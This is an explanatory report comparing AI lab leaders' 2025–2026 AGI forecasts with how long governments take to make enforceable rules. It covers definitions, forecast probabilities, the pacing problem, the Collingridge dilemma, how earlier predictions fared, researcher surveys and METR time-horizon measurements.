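# Short AGI timelines from AI lab leaders and the slower pace of government policy

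## What is being compared: forecasts of AGI and the time it takes to make rules

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Leaders of the main AI companies expect it within about one to five years, and some say it has already arrived. Laws usually take several years to pass and come into force. If the leaders are roughly right, the first binding rules written with AGI in mind could start to apply after AGI exists.

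In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued that AI was advancing faster than governments were making policy. He wrote that AI models could barely produce a coherent line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the software at leading AI companies. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time, he wrote, AI could go "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses", his image for what he calls powerful AI. He thought governments were usually right to move slowly because their powers are so serious, but he judged that even policymakers' latest moves were at least a year behind the technology.

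Amodei is an interested party, since Anthropic would have to obey the rules he recommends and published its own legislative proposal alongside the essay. His claim covers both when a certain kind of AI will arrive and how long governments take to make rules, and each part depends heavily on exactly what one counts.

### AGI, powerful AI and superintelligence

The term AGI has meant different things from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces it to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in practically any operation that needs it. Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, independently coined the term again in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book's definition was less demanding. It required a reasonable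 degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve many kinds of complex problems in different settings, and the capacity to learn to solve unfamiliar ones. An executive using the book's definition could say AGI is here while a rival using Gubrud's says it is years away, even if they agree on the facts.

Researchers have tried to define AGI more precisely. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) criticizes the "constantly moving goalpost" and proposes a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. The score is based on a long-established psychological theory that divides human intelligence into broad and narrow abilities. Burnell and colleagues prefer a profile to a single score. They list ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. For each faculty, they would give the same tasks to AI systems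 and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate what share of the adults each system outperforms. A system could be said to be "matching humans" if it scored above the human median on all ten faculties, or only if it reached the 99th percentile on all ten.

The choice between those two bars can move a date by years. The paper gives no dates, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that human scores follow a bell curve and that an AI system's weakest faculty improves by half a standard deviation a year. The 99th percentile lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the median, so the system would clear the stricter bar about 4.7 years after the easier one. At a full standard deviation a year, the gap would be 2.3 years. These rates are invented, and real progress will not be so steady. Still, two forecasters who expect exactly the same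 technology could name 2028 and 2032, and seem to disagree, because they use different bars.

Both bars require all ten faculties, so a system meets either one only when its weakest faculty does. Averaging across faculties will put AGI at an earlier date, because strength in mathematics can make up for weakness in learning from experience, and so will testing the model together with its tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend including tools, though they concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

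Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The word "geniuses" sets the bar well above the median adult, and in his essay he imagines a country of 100 million of them, with ten million working on military strategy and another ten million on general scientific advancement. A single system as able as a good office worker would fall far short of this, though it could count as AGI on many definitions.

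Superintelligence, a still higher bar, means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that rebrands AI as "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). In federal documents written since then, the phrase may refer to any AI.

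### What a date in a forecast means

Even with a fixed definition, nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so an honest forecast spreads probability over many dates. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2036, with the remaining 20% for later or never. This forecaster can truthfully say that AGI "could arrive by 2027", but not that it has even odds of arriving by then, because their forecast doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030. Headlines tend to report both claims as "AGI by 2027".

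Forecasts are even harder to interpret when they depend on a condition. Amodei wrote that powerful AI is "likely" if the scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI capabilities rise with computing power, continue for another year or two. He did not give a number for the chance that the pattern continues or for the chance of powerful AI if it does. A reader who puts the first at 80% and takes "likely" to mean 70% gets a 56% chance of powerful AI by this route, while a reader who puts both at 60% gets 36%. Since the forecast is consistent with probabilities above and below 50%, it would be a mistake to quote it as an unconditional prediction for 2028.

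The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. It says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stall, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI starts to speed up AI research.

The number a legislator most needs from such a spread is the probability that AGI arrives before a given rule takes effect. For the imaginary forecaster, that probability is 10% for a rule that takes effect at the end of 2027 and 50% for one that takes effect at the end of 2030. A government that needs three years to make a rule has reason to care about the early tail of the forecast, even if it thinks the median is a decade away.

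### Lead time and its four stages

Lead time is the four-stage period from a decision to regulate until a rule binds companies and an authority can enforce it.

A proposal must first get onto the agenda. Somebody has to draft it, find sponsors and win time from a busy committee or ministry. AI proposals also compete with one another. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that US federal and state legislatures have introduced hundreds of AI-related bills in the last few years.

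The next stage is passage, which includes hearings, amendments, votes and signature. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports that this took 445 days for a US act on AI training for the government's purchasing staff, and 664 days for a flood-forecasting act that discusses AI as a possible research priority. Neither act placed any burden on AI companies, and there is little reason to expect a contested bill to pass faster. The same paper notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 fewer than 100 days after GPT-5. Comparing that interval with the time it takes to pass a law somewhat exaggerates the case for alarm, because a point release is a much smaller event than a new generation of models.

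Many statutes then leave the details to an agency. In rulemaking, the agency drafts binding rules, takes comments, publishes a final text and may have to defend it in court. In the last stage, application and enforcement, the duties start to apply, and the regulator hires people who can check compliance and gains the power to issue fines or block a product.

The lead time ends only when somebody can enforce the duties. Suppose a president signs a law in January 2027 that gives an agency 18 months to write the rules, gives companies another six months to comply, and delays fines for a further year. Nobody can enforce it fully until January 2030, three years after the signing. Some stages can overlap or be skipped. A statute that spells out its own technical duties needs no rulemaking, and an executive order needs no vote in Congress, though it can do only what existing law allows.

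Some delay also comes before rulemaking starts, because a government must first notice the problem. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other machines, separates this observational lag from the institutional lag that follows. Its example is AI that changes the tasks within a job, which official statistics may miss because they count only jobs.

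### The pacing problem

Lawyers were using the term "pacing problem" well before the current AI boom to describe the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that the gap was widening because technologies were accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, he argued, obsolete rules still govern some problems, and other problems get no meaningful oversight.

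Clean-air law offers a good example of how rules become obsolete. The introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), the book that contains Marchant's chapter, describes how Congress tied compliance requirements to the ozone standard of the day and made no allowance for a new one. Yet the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Anyone who read the whole statute and expected science to progress could have foreseen that any update would make the old requirements absurd.

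A similar problem has already occurred with AI rules. Bengio and colleagues observe that the capabilities of the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their example is the compute threshold, a rule that applies extra requirements to a model once its training has used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which does not bring it any closer to the threshold.

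Not everyone accepts that regulation generally lags behind technology. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which questioned a panel of experts on European AI policy, quotes one who called regulatory lag "an old argument and not universally true". In this respondent's view, regulation sets out the values that new technologies must meet, so it does not have to change for each new product. The objection is stronger for broadly worded duties, such as a ban on selling dangerous products, which can apply to many generations of products. It is weaker when a rule must name a test, a number or a category of model, as rules for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) often do. Marchant's own proposed remedies included principles-based regulation, faster rulemaking and clauses that make a law expire on a set date.

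### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a faster legislature would have to know what rules to write. David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and Croy (1996) reconstructs his argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have them while they can still change it, which is seldom possible. Early on, change is easy, but too little is known to justify it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge put it. In his example, the car's design was easy to alter in 1908, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Seventy years later the harms were plain, but so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things too.

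*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (Thierer, 2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as simply a restatement of the pacing problem, with more stress on social causes. Carvão and colleagues treat the two as separate difficulties, one compounding the other, which seems more accurate. A parliament that could pass and enforce a law in a day would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would not have known what to do about cars. Ignorance delays the decision to regulate and slow procedure delays everything after it, so both add to the lead time.

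Collingridge still thought control was possible. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect this advice, which also includes keeping several technical options open and limiting how much society depends on any one of them. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much of it to pay for without predicting how bad the mistakes will be, and Collingridge had ruled out such predictions. Croy argues instead that prediction comes in degrees, and that our knowledge of most technologies falls between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), add that Collingridge never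 specified what he meant by "early" and "late".

That vagueness matters for AI because much of the policy argument is about which of the two it is now. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Amodei believes the balance has shifted. He writes that the exact form of the risks was unclear in 2023 and 2024, so Anthropic came to favour laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices. He argues from Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety rules that when a rigid list of requirements is fixed in advance, items that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. By June 2026 he held that the risks, above all in cybersecurity, had become clear enough to justify binding tests.

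On his account, the evidence became undeniable in the first half of 2026, and powerful AI is likely within a year or two if the trend holds. That leaves a year or two to act on the evidence before it is too late, about as long as Congress took to pass the bill on training purchasing staff.

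## What lab leaders predict, and how their earlier predictions fared

Amodei's forecast of a year or two, if the trend holds, falls between those of other industry leaders. OpenAI president Greg Brockman believes that AGI arrived in September 2026. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in October that it was two to three years away, and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said earlier in the year that it was nowhere near. All of them have access to much the same public models, so much of the disagreement must be about what counts as AGI.

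### The latest predictions

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave his date in interviews for Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), a profile in TIME. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) summarized it as an estimate that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December. Brockman spoke about a week later at the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, and Constantin quotes him in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reports Hassabis's forecast from a Wall Street Journal profile. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Pushes AGI Goal Forward* summarizes what Elon Musk told the staff of his AI company, xAI, in late 2025. The source for Nadella is the weakest of these, an AivoraAI blog post titled *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*.

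| Speaker | Wording | Definition | Date or range | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (June 2026) | "likely", if the scaling laws continue for another year or two | Powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "Likely", on that condition |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (August 2026) | In paraphrase: OpenAI will declare AGI achieved internally | AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | By December 2026 | An estimate, with no number |
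| Greg Brockman, OpenAI (September 2026) | "I think we're there" | As for Altman | Already here | A personal belief; he left readers to decide |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (October 2026) | "It's soon"; "I'm updating nearer and nearer" | The full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2028 to October 2029 | No number |
| Elon Musk, xAI (December 2025) | In paraphrase: possible within two years, perhaps in 2026 | None given; in 2024 he spoke of AI "smarter than any one human" | 2026 or 2027 | "Possible" |
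| Satya Nadella, Microsoft (early 2026) | "I don't think we are anywhere close" | None given | None | A flat denial |

Nobody in the table attaches a probability to a date. Musk came closest when he gave xAI's coming Grok 5 model a 10% chance of reaching AGI, a figure The Hans India also reports. So legislators have to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, if Hassabis is 80% sure of his range and thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before it as after it, he gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before October 2028. If he is 50% sure, the chance is 25%.

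Hassabis also has a stricter definition of AGI than OpenAI. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition by being very good at office work and software. Hassabis requires every human cognitive ability, and according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), he also requires consistent reasoning and original ideas, which he finds missing from current models.

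He has proposed a test for the last of these. Developers would train a system only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries, then see whether it made the discovery by itself. Reports differ on the details. In Kanchwala's version, the knowledge stops at 1911 and the target is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) gives the cutoff as 1901 and the target as Einstein's 1905 papers on special relativity, the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion. Neither version would work on existing models, because their training data already covers relativity. A developer would have to train a new model on the much smaller body of text that survives from before the cutoff, and if it failed, the shortage of text might be the reason. The test is clear enough as a definition, but it won't settle in practice whether AGI has arrived.

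### The claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and ended his briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Reporters disagreed about whether the company also claimed this. Franzen wrote that OpenAI says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, but Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI and that the view was Brockman's own.

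When reporters asked Brockman about AGI, he called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The term had done so under an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. A less cynical reading is possible because Brockman may well believe his description, but he gave it when doing so had no downside for OpenAI.

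Altman had gone back and forth for months on how close AGI was. Early in 2026 he told Forbes "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then said a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He conceded that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. In July he called AGI very close and placed GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Later that month, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman believed the singularity, which the article describes as AI surpassing humans, had arrived. In August he said that OpenAI would declare AGI by December, which, taken literally, conflicts with his reported view in July that AI had already surpassed humans.

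Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, made a more limited claim in the last week of August. He told investors that AGI had been achieved for many tasks, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). Nvidia had just announced a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI agent must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game. Its engineers used an existing model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30% by itself, and added a lasting memory and a supervisor program that steered it away from unproductive strategies. Within hours, François Chollet, who created the test, pointed out that Nvidia had completed the public demonstration games, not the benchmark itself. Even a valid score would have supported only Huang's claim about many tasks, which falls short of general intelligence.

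If AGI arrived on September 3, 2026, as claimed, the probability that it precedes any rule not yet in force is 100%, whether the legislature takes six months or six years to pass it. That probability can no longer help anyone choose between a fast rule and a slow one.

In the earlier example, a president signs a law in January 2027 and nobody can fully enforce it until January 2030. AGI would exist for 40 months before full enforcement by Brockman's reckoning, and for between three and 15 months by Hassabis's. Google DeepMind competes closely with OpenAI, and Hassabis gave his forecast seven weeks after Astra came out, so very little of that difference can reflect different beliefs about the state of the technology, and most of it comes from their definitions of AGI.

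A government that accepts Brockman's claim can still ask whether its rules will be ready for a later milestone, such as Amodei's powerful AI or superintelligence. This is reasonable because the dangers that worry lawmakers depend on what a system can do, not on what it is called. OpenAI had designated Astra as its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which it defines as potentially being able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Constantin points out that the US government's review of the model before release was voluntary, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. On the day Brockman made his claim, neither could have required OpenAI to wait for its approval.

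### How the dates have moved since 2023

A forecaster who has been wrong before may have been too early or too late, and the two errors call for opposite corrections. One rough measure is the change in the predicted date divided by the time between the two predictions. It is zero if the forecaster never moves the date, one if AGI always looks equally far away, and negative if the date moves earlier.

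Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI have moved closer. In May 2023 he said that AGI could be a few years away, maybe within a decade. In March 2025 he said five to ten years, a range 程 says he had long held. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports his predictions through 2026. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the main bottleneck. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take a year at most, and in October he said two to three. Kanchwala notes that other outlets quote him giving longer ranges in January and February, so the exact path is uncertain.

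Between March 2025 and October 2026, the middle of his range went from seven and a half years away to two and a half. Nineteen months of that five-year drop are due to time passing, and the other three years and five months are due to him moving his prediction earlier. This gives a score of about −2.2.

Hassabis's remark that he is "updating nearer and nearer" is a little odd, because a good forecast already includes the news its maker expects. Someone who expects to shorten a forecast again next year should shorten it now. If anything, his record suggests that he tends to react too slowly, so a reader could defend a date slightly earlier than his. But two or three revisions are not much evidence, and a slowdown in 2027 would push his forecast later again.

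Musk's predicted date for AGI first moved earlier, then later. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he expected AI smarter than humans in five or six years, which meant 2028 or 2029. By April 2024 he had brought this forward to about the end of 2025. In December 2025 he told his staff that AGI was possible within two years and could arrive in 2026. His date had slipped by one to two years in 20 months, a score of 0.6 to 1.2, so he still put AGI roughly as far away as he had in April 2024.

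Amodei's dates have slipped only slightly, but he has also changed what he is predicting. In August 2023 he said that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In October 2024 he wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI, which he described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted AI that would beat nearly everyone at nearly every task in two to three years, between January 2027 and January 2028, a forecast Kanchwala also mentions. His June 2026 essay implies mid-2027 to mid-2028, a slip of about five months over 17 months, which gives a score of 0.3. On this measure he has been steadier than Musk or Hassabis, though all his main deadlines are still in the future.

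Altman's forecasts can't be compared directly because he keeps predicting different things. Early in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and thought superintelligence possible "in a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then would be mid-2030, and four thousand would be the end of 2035. In September 2025 he told Die Welt that he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Soon afterwards, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, OpenAI set goals of AI "research interns" in 2026 and a fully independent AI researcher by 2028. Less than a year later, Altman gave the December 2026 date for AGI. That is earlier than most of his previous forecasts, but the change could be the result of a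 less demanding definition of AGI as easily as of faster progress.

### Predictions that have come due

Musk's forecast of April 2024 is the easiest to check. He guessed that AI would "probably" be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2024). On the ordinary reading, a single system would outperform any person at what that person does best, and no such system existed by then. Musk implicitly agreed, since he was telling his staff in December 2025 that AGI was still to come. Models did beat nearly everyone in exams and programming contests in 2025, and a defender could narrow the claim to those, but "smarter than any one human" means much more.

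If Musk meant 70% by "probably", he allowed a 30% chance of being wrong. The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. At 70%, Musk scores 0.49, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. After the deadline, events moved closer to his prediction. If Brockman is right about Astra, Musk was about eight months early; on Hassabis's dates, he was three or four years early. Musk's second forecast in the same interview, that AI would be smarter than every human on Earth within five years, runs until 2029.

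Amodei made his best-known short-term prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, on March 10, 2025. He said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. He added that programmers would still have to specify the design and the conditions. The six-month deadline passed in September 2025.

Amodei's prediction was wrong if he meant the whole software industry, as most listeners assumed because he named no company. In April 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that well over 30% of the company's new code involved accepted AI suggestions. Google was an early and enthusiastic user of AI coding tools, so the industry as a whole is very unlikely to have reached 90% five months later. In October 2025 Amodei maintained that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies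 it worked with. If so, it was accurate for Anthropic to within weeks.

The percentage also depends on which lines are counted. Suppose a company's engineers write 100,000 lines that all go into the product, and AI writes 900,000, of which the engineers keep 400,000. AI has written 90% of all the lines but only 80% of those in the product. It may have done much less than 80% of the work, since deciding what to build takes time and produces no code.

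After both deadlines passed, the trend continued in the direction Amodei had predicted. In June 2026 he wrote that AI produced most of the software at leading AI companies, which was still short of the "essentially all" he had suggested for March 2026. His March 2025 prediction would have been quite accurate if it had been set a year later and applied only to AI companies.

In November 2024 an interviewer asked Altman what he was excited about for the coming year. He answered "AGI", then said he was more excited about having a child. Many people have since quoted this as a forecast of AGI in 2025. AGI did not arrive that year, but the remark was hardly a forecast, and it would be unfair to count it as one. When rumours spread in January 2025 that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, Altman disputed them and told his followers to lower their expectations.

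The other remark was a real but cautious prediction that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". Companies did start using agents that year, mainly for programming, so the first half came true, though the words "first" and "might" made it hard to get wrong. The second half has much less support. 字母榜's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 interview in which Altman said he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software business as soon as it came out in 2023. He said this had not happened because the economy has enormous inertia, and that everyone had been too optimistic about timing.

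At least one of Altman's predictions was too cautious. He told Die Welt that by 2030 he expected a model to do something "that we ourselves cannot do". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in the week after Astra's launch, OpenAI revealed that a stronger unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. That is a fair example of what he described, and it came about four years before his deadline. He wasn't wrong, because he had given 2030 as the latest date, but anyone who planned around that date would have been unprepared.

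OpenAI also met its goal of an AI research intern on time, by its own account. Latent Space reported in August that Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, considered Astra to be that intern, and OpenAI confirmed it in September. The target had a specific month, unlike most AGI forecasts. But OpenAI chose the goal, built the system and judged the result itself. Altman's December date for AGI has the same weakness to a greater degree, because he predicted an announcement by his own company and can decide whether it makes one.

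The leaders have predicted AI's abilities better than how soon AI would affect the rest of the world. Musk's miss in 2025 is the main exception. This difference matters when a government interprets their predictions, because some rules deal with a model's abilities, such as finding security holes, and others deal with slower effects, such as lost jobs.

### Incentives and inside knowledge

Saying that AGI is near also helps a chief executive raise money. When Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build it, Futurism observed that the claim suited the company's need for ever more money and computing power. The pressure has grown since then. 新智元 ties Altman's December 2026 date to OpenAI's plan to go public in 2027, by which time it expects a rival to have listed already, with a profit and twice the valuation. This is a journalist's theory about his motives, and he may sincerely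 believe the forecast. But a forecast is weaker evidence if the person would have made it whether or not AGI was near.

A lab leader's financial motive for predicting AGI soon justifies a lower probability, not a later date. A share sale, for example, makes a leader's statement weaker evidence for AGI in 2028, so the listener should stay closer to whatever they believed before, but it doesn't suggest that AGI will come in 2031 instead. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a listener starts with a 30% chance of AGI within three years, and a leader who has good evidence for it would say so 90% of the time. If a leader with nothing to sell would say the same without good evidence 20% of the time, hearing it from that person should raise the listener's estimate to about 66%. If a leader with investors to please would say it without good evidence 60% of the time, the estimate should rise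 only to 39%.

Recruitment has a similar effect. Talented researchers want to work where they think the most important things are about to happen, so a leader who says AGI is 20 years off will struggle to hire them. People who already expect AGI soon are also more likely to found or join an AI company. The leaders' predictions are therefore not independent, and agreement among several of them deserves only slightly more weight than one prediction alone. Kanchwala similarly argues that Hassabis and Amodei use different definitions and that agreeing on a number doesn't make it right.

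Companies that sell products to a schedule also tend to announce early and deliver late. Fortune's 2024 article lists examples from Musk's record outside AI. He had promised self-driving Teslas for years, the Cybertruck came out more than two years late, and he had moved a first flight to Mars from 2024 to 2029. Most of what he promised arrived late or remained plausible on a longer schedule, so the right correction is a later date. Adding a year or two to Musk's AI forecasts fits both this history and the slip in his AGI dates since 2024. The same adjustment would be a mistake for Hassabis, whose dates have moved earlier.

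A short forecast can help a company that wants a particular law, as Amodei's supports the legislation Anthropic drafted, but it can hurt a company that wants to avoid regulation. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. If he is right, OpenAI's leaders talk about AGI even though it strengthens the case for rules their company opposes. That makes their talk somewhat more believable, though the investment it attracts may outweigh the harm to their lobbying. Hassabis thinks it is too early to regulate, and his forecast of two to three years undermines that argument, so it is unlikely to be a lobbying tactic. Denials need the same scrutiny. Nadella was not a disinterested judge either, because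 Microsoft once had a contract with OpenAI in which the arrival of AGI mattered.

A cautious reader can accept only the part of each statement that the speaker is in a position to know, without believing that the leaders are lying. Where the wording is vague, this means accepting a narrower claim. When Amodei says that AI writes 90% of the code, the reader can accept it for Anthropic and wait for evidence about other companies. When Huang says that AGI has been achieved for many tasks, the reader can accept "many tasks" and leave out "AGI". Altman admits that he misjudged how fast businesses change, so the reader can assume later dates for his predictions about the economy, even where his predictions about the technology need no adjustment.

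Lab leaders know things that outsiders don't. Pachocki could judge Astra's performance as a research intern before the public had used it, and OpenAI already had a stronger model when it launched Astra. A lab leader who says the next model will be much better has often already seen it. Altman admitted in July that he might be too confident about OpenAI's progress and its coming models, but Astra was a large step forward when it appeared. This access is a good reason to discount leaders' predictions about the next six months or so very little, and perhaps to trust them more than those of independent experts.

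This advantage shrinks quickly for predictions further ahead. Lab leaders can tell from an unreleased model what their company will probably sell next year, but not whether the same methods will still work in 2028, or whether the money and electricity for larger training runs will be available. On those questions they are extrapolating a trend, as outsiders would, though they have better data on the recent past and a larger stake in the answer. Hassabis's range of late 2028 to late 2029 is well beyond what he could predict from any model his company could have finished testing.

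## What surveys, forecasters and capability measurements say

Outsiders have less to gain than AI lab leaders from predicting that AGI will arrive early. Academic researchers gave much later dates, but the best-known surveys of them are old. Since the autumn of 2026, some prominent forecasters have moved their predictions to within a year or two of the leaders' dates, and the tests they rely on show faster progress than in 2025. Much of that shift in predictions is based on data from one company, Anthropic.

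### Surveys of AI researchers

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 10% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The survey defined this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked other respondents when it would be possible to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply, and they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

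An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Instead, the median date for occupations was 69 years later. In the 2022 survey the dates for tasks and occupations had been 2060 and 2164, so about a year of news, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, moved them 13 and 48 years earlier. Medians that shift this much with the wording and the news can't be the basis for planning around any particular decade. The 10% estimate is more useful because it shows that even in 2023, and on a very demanding definition, the researchers as a group did not think 2027 absurd.

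They also tended to expect specific abilities too late. Todd (2025) notes in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that respondents in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2027, but models could arguably do this by 2023.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in March 2025. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method, not about when AGI would arrive, and "current approaches" is vague. Developers have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) and into agents that use tools. Respondents could be right that scaling alone would fail and still underestimate how soon another approach would work.

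The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy. In its first results, from November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance that a "rapid" scenario would best describe AI in 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The experts gave a 28% chance to a slow scenario, in which AI is little more than a useful assistant. Each scenario combines many abilities, so an expert who expected AI to program superbly but write mediocre novels had to pick the closest match. All of these results predate the models released in 2026.

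### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in units that a legislator can picture. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR first collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software and research, and times skilled people on as many as it can. It then runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

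$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. If *b* were 0.8, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under five hours. Neither figure measures how long the model itself spends working, which may be far less.

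In March 2025, METR first estimated the best model's time horizon at about an hour, with horizons doubling every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, reported a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is reasonably close to METR's figure given that the tasks have changed.

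The exact horizons are uncertain. Of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 set that would take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and had estimated the rest. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at five hours and 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under three hours to over 12. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in the analysis lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

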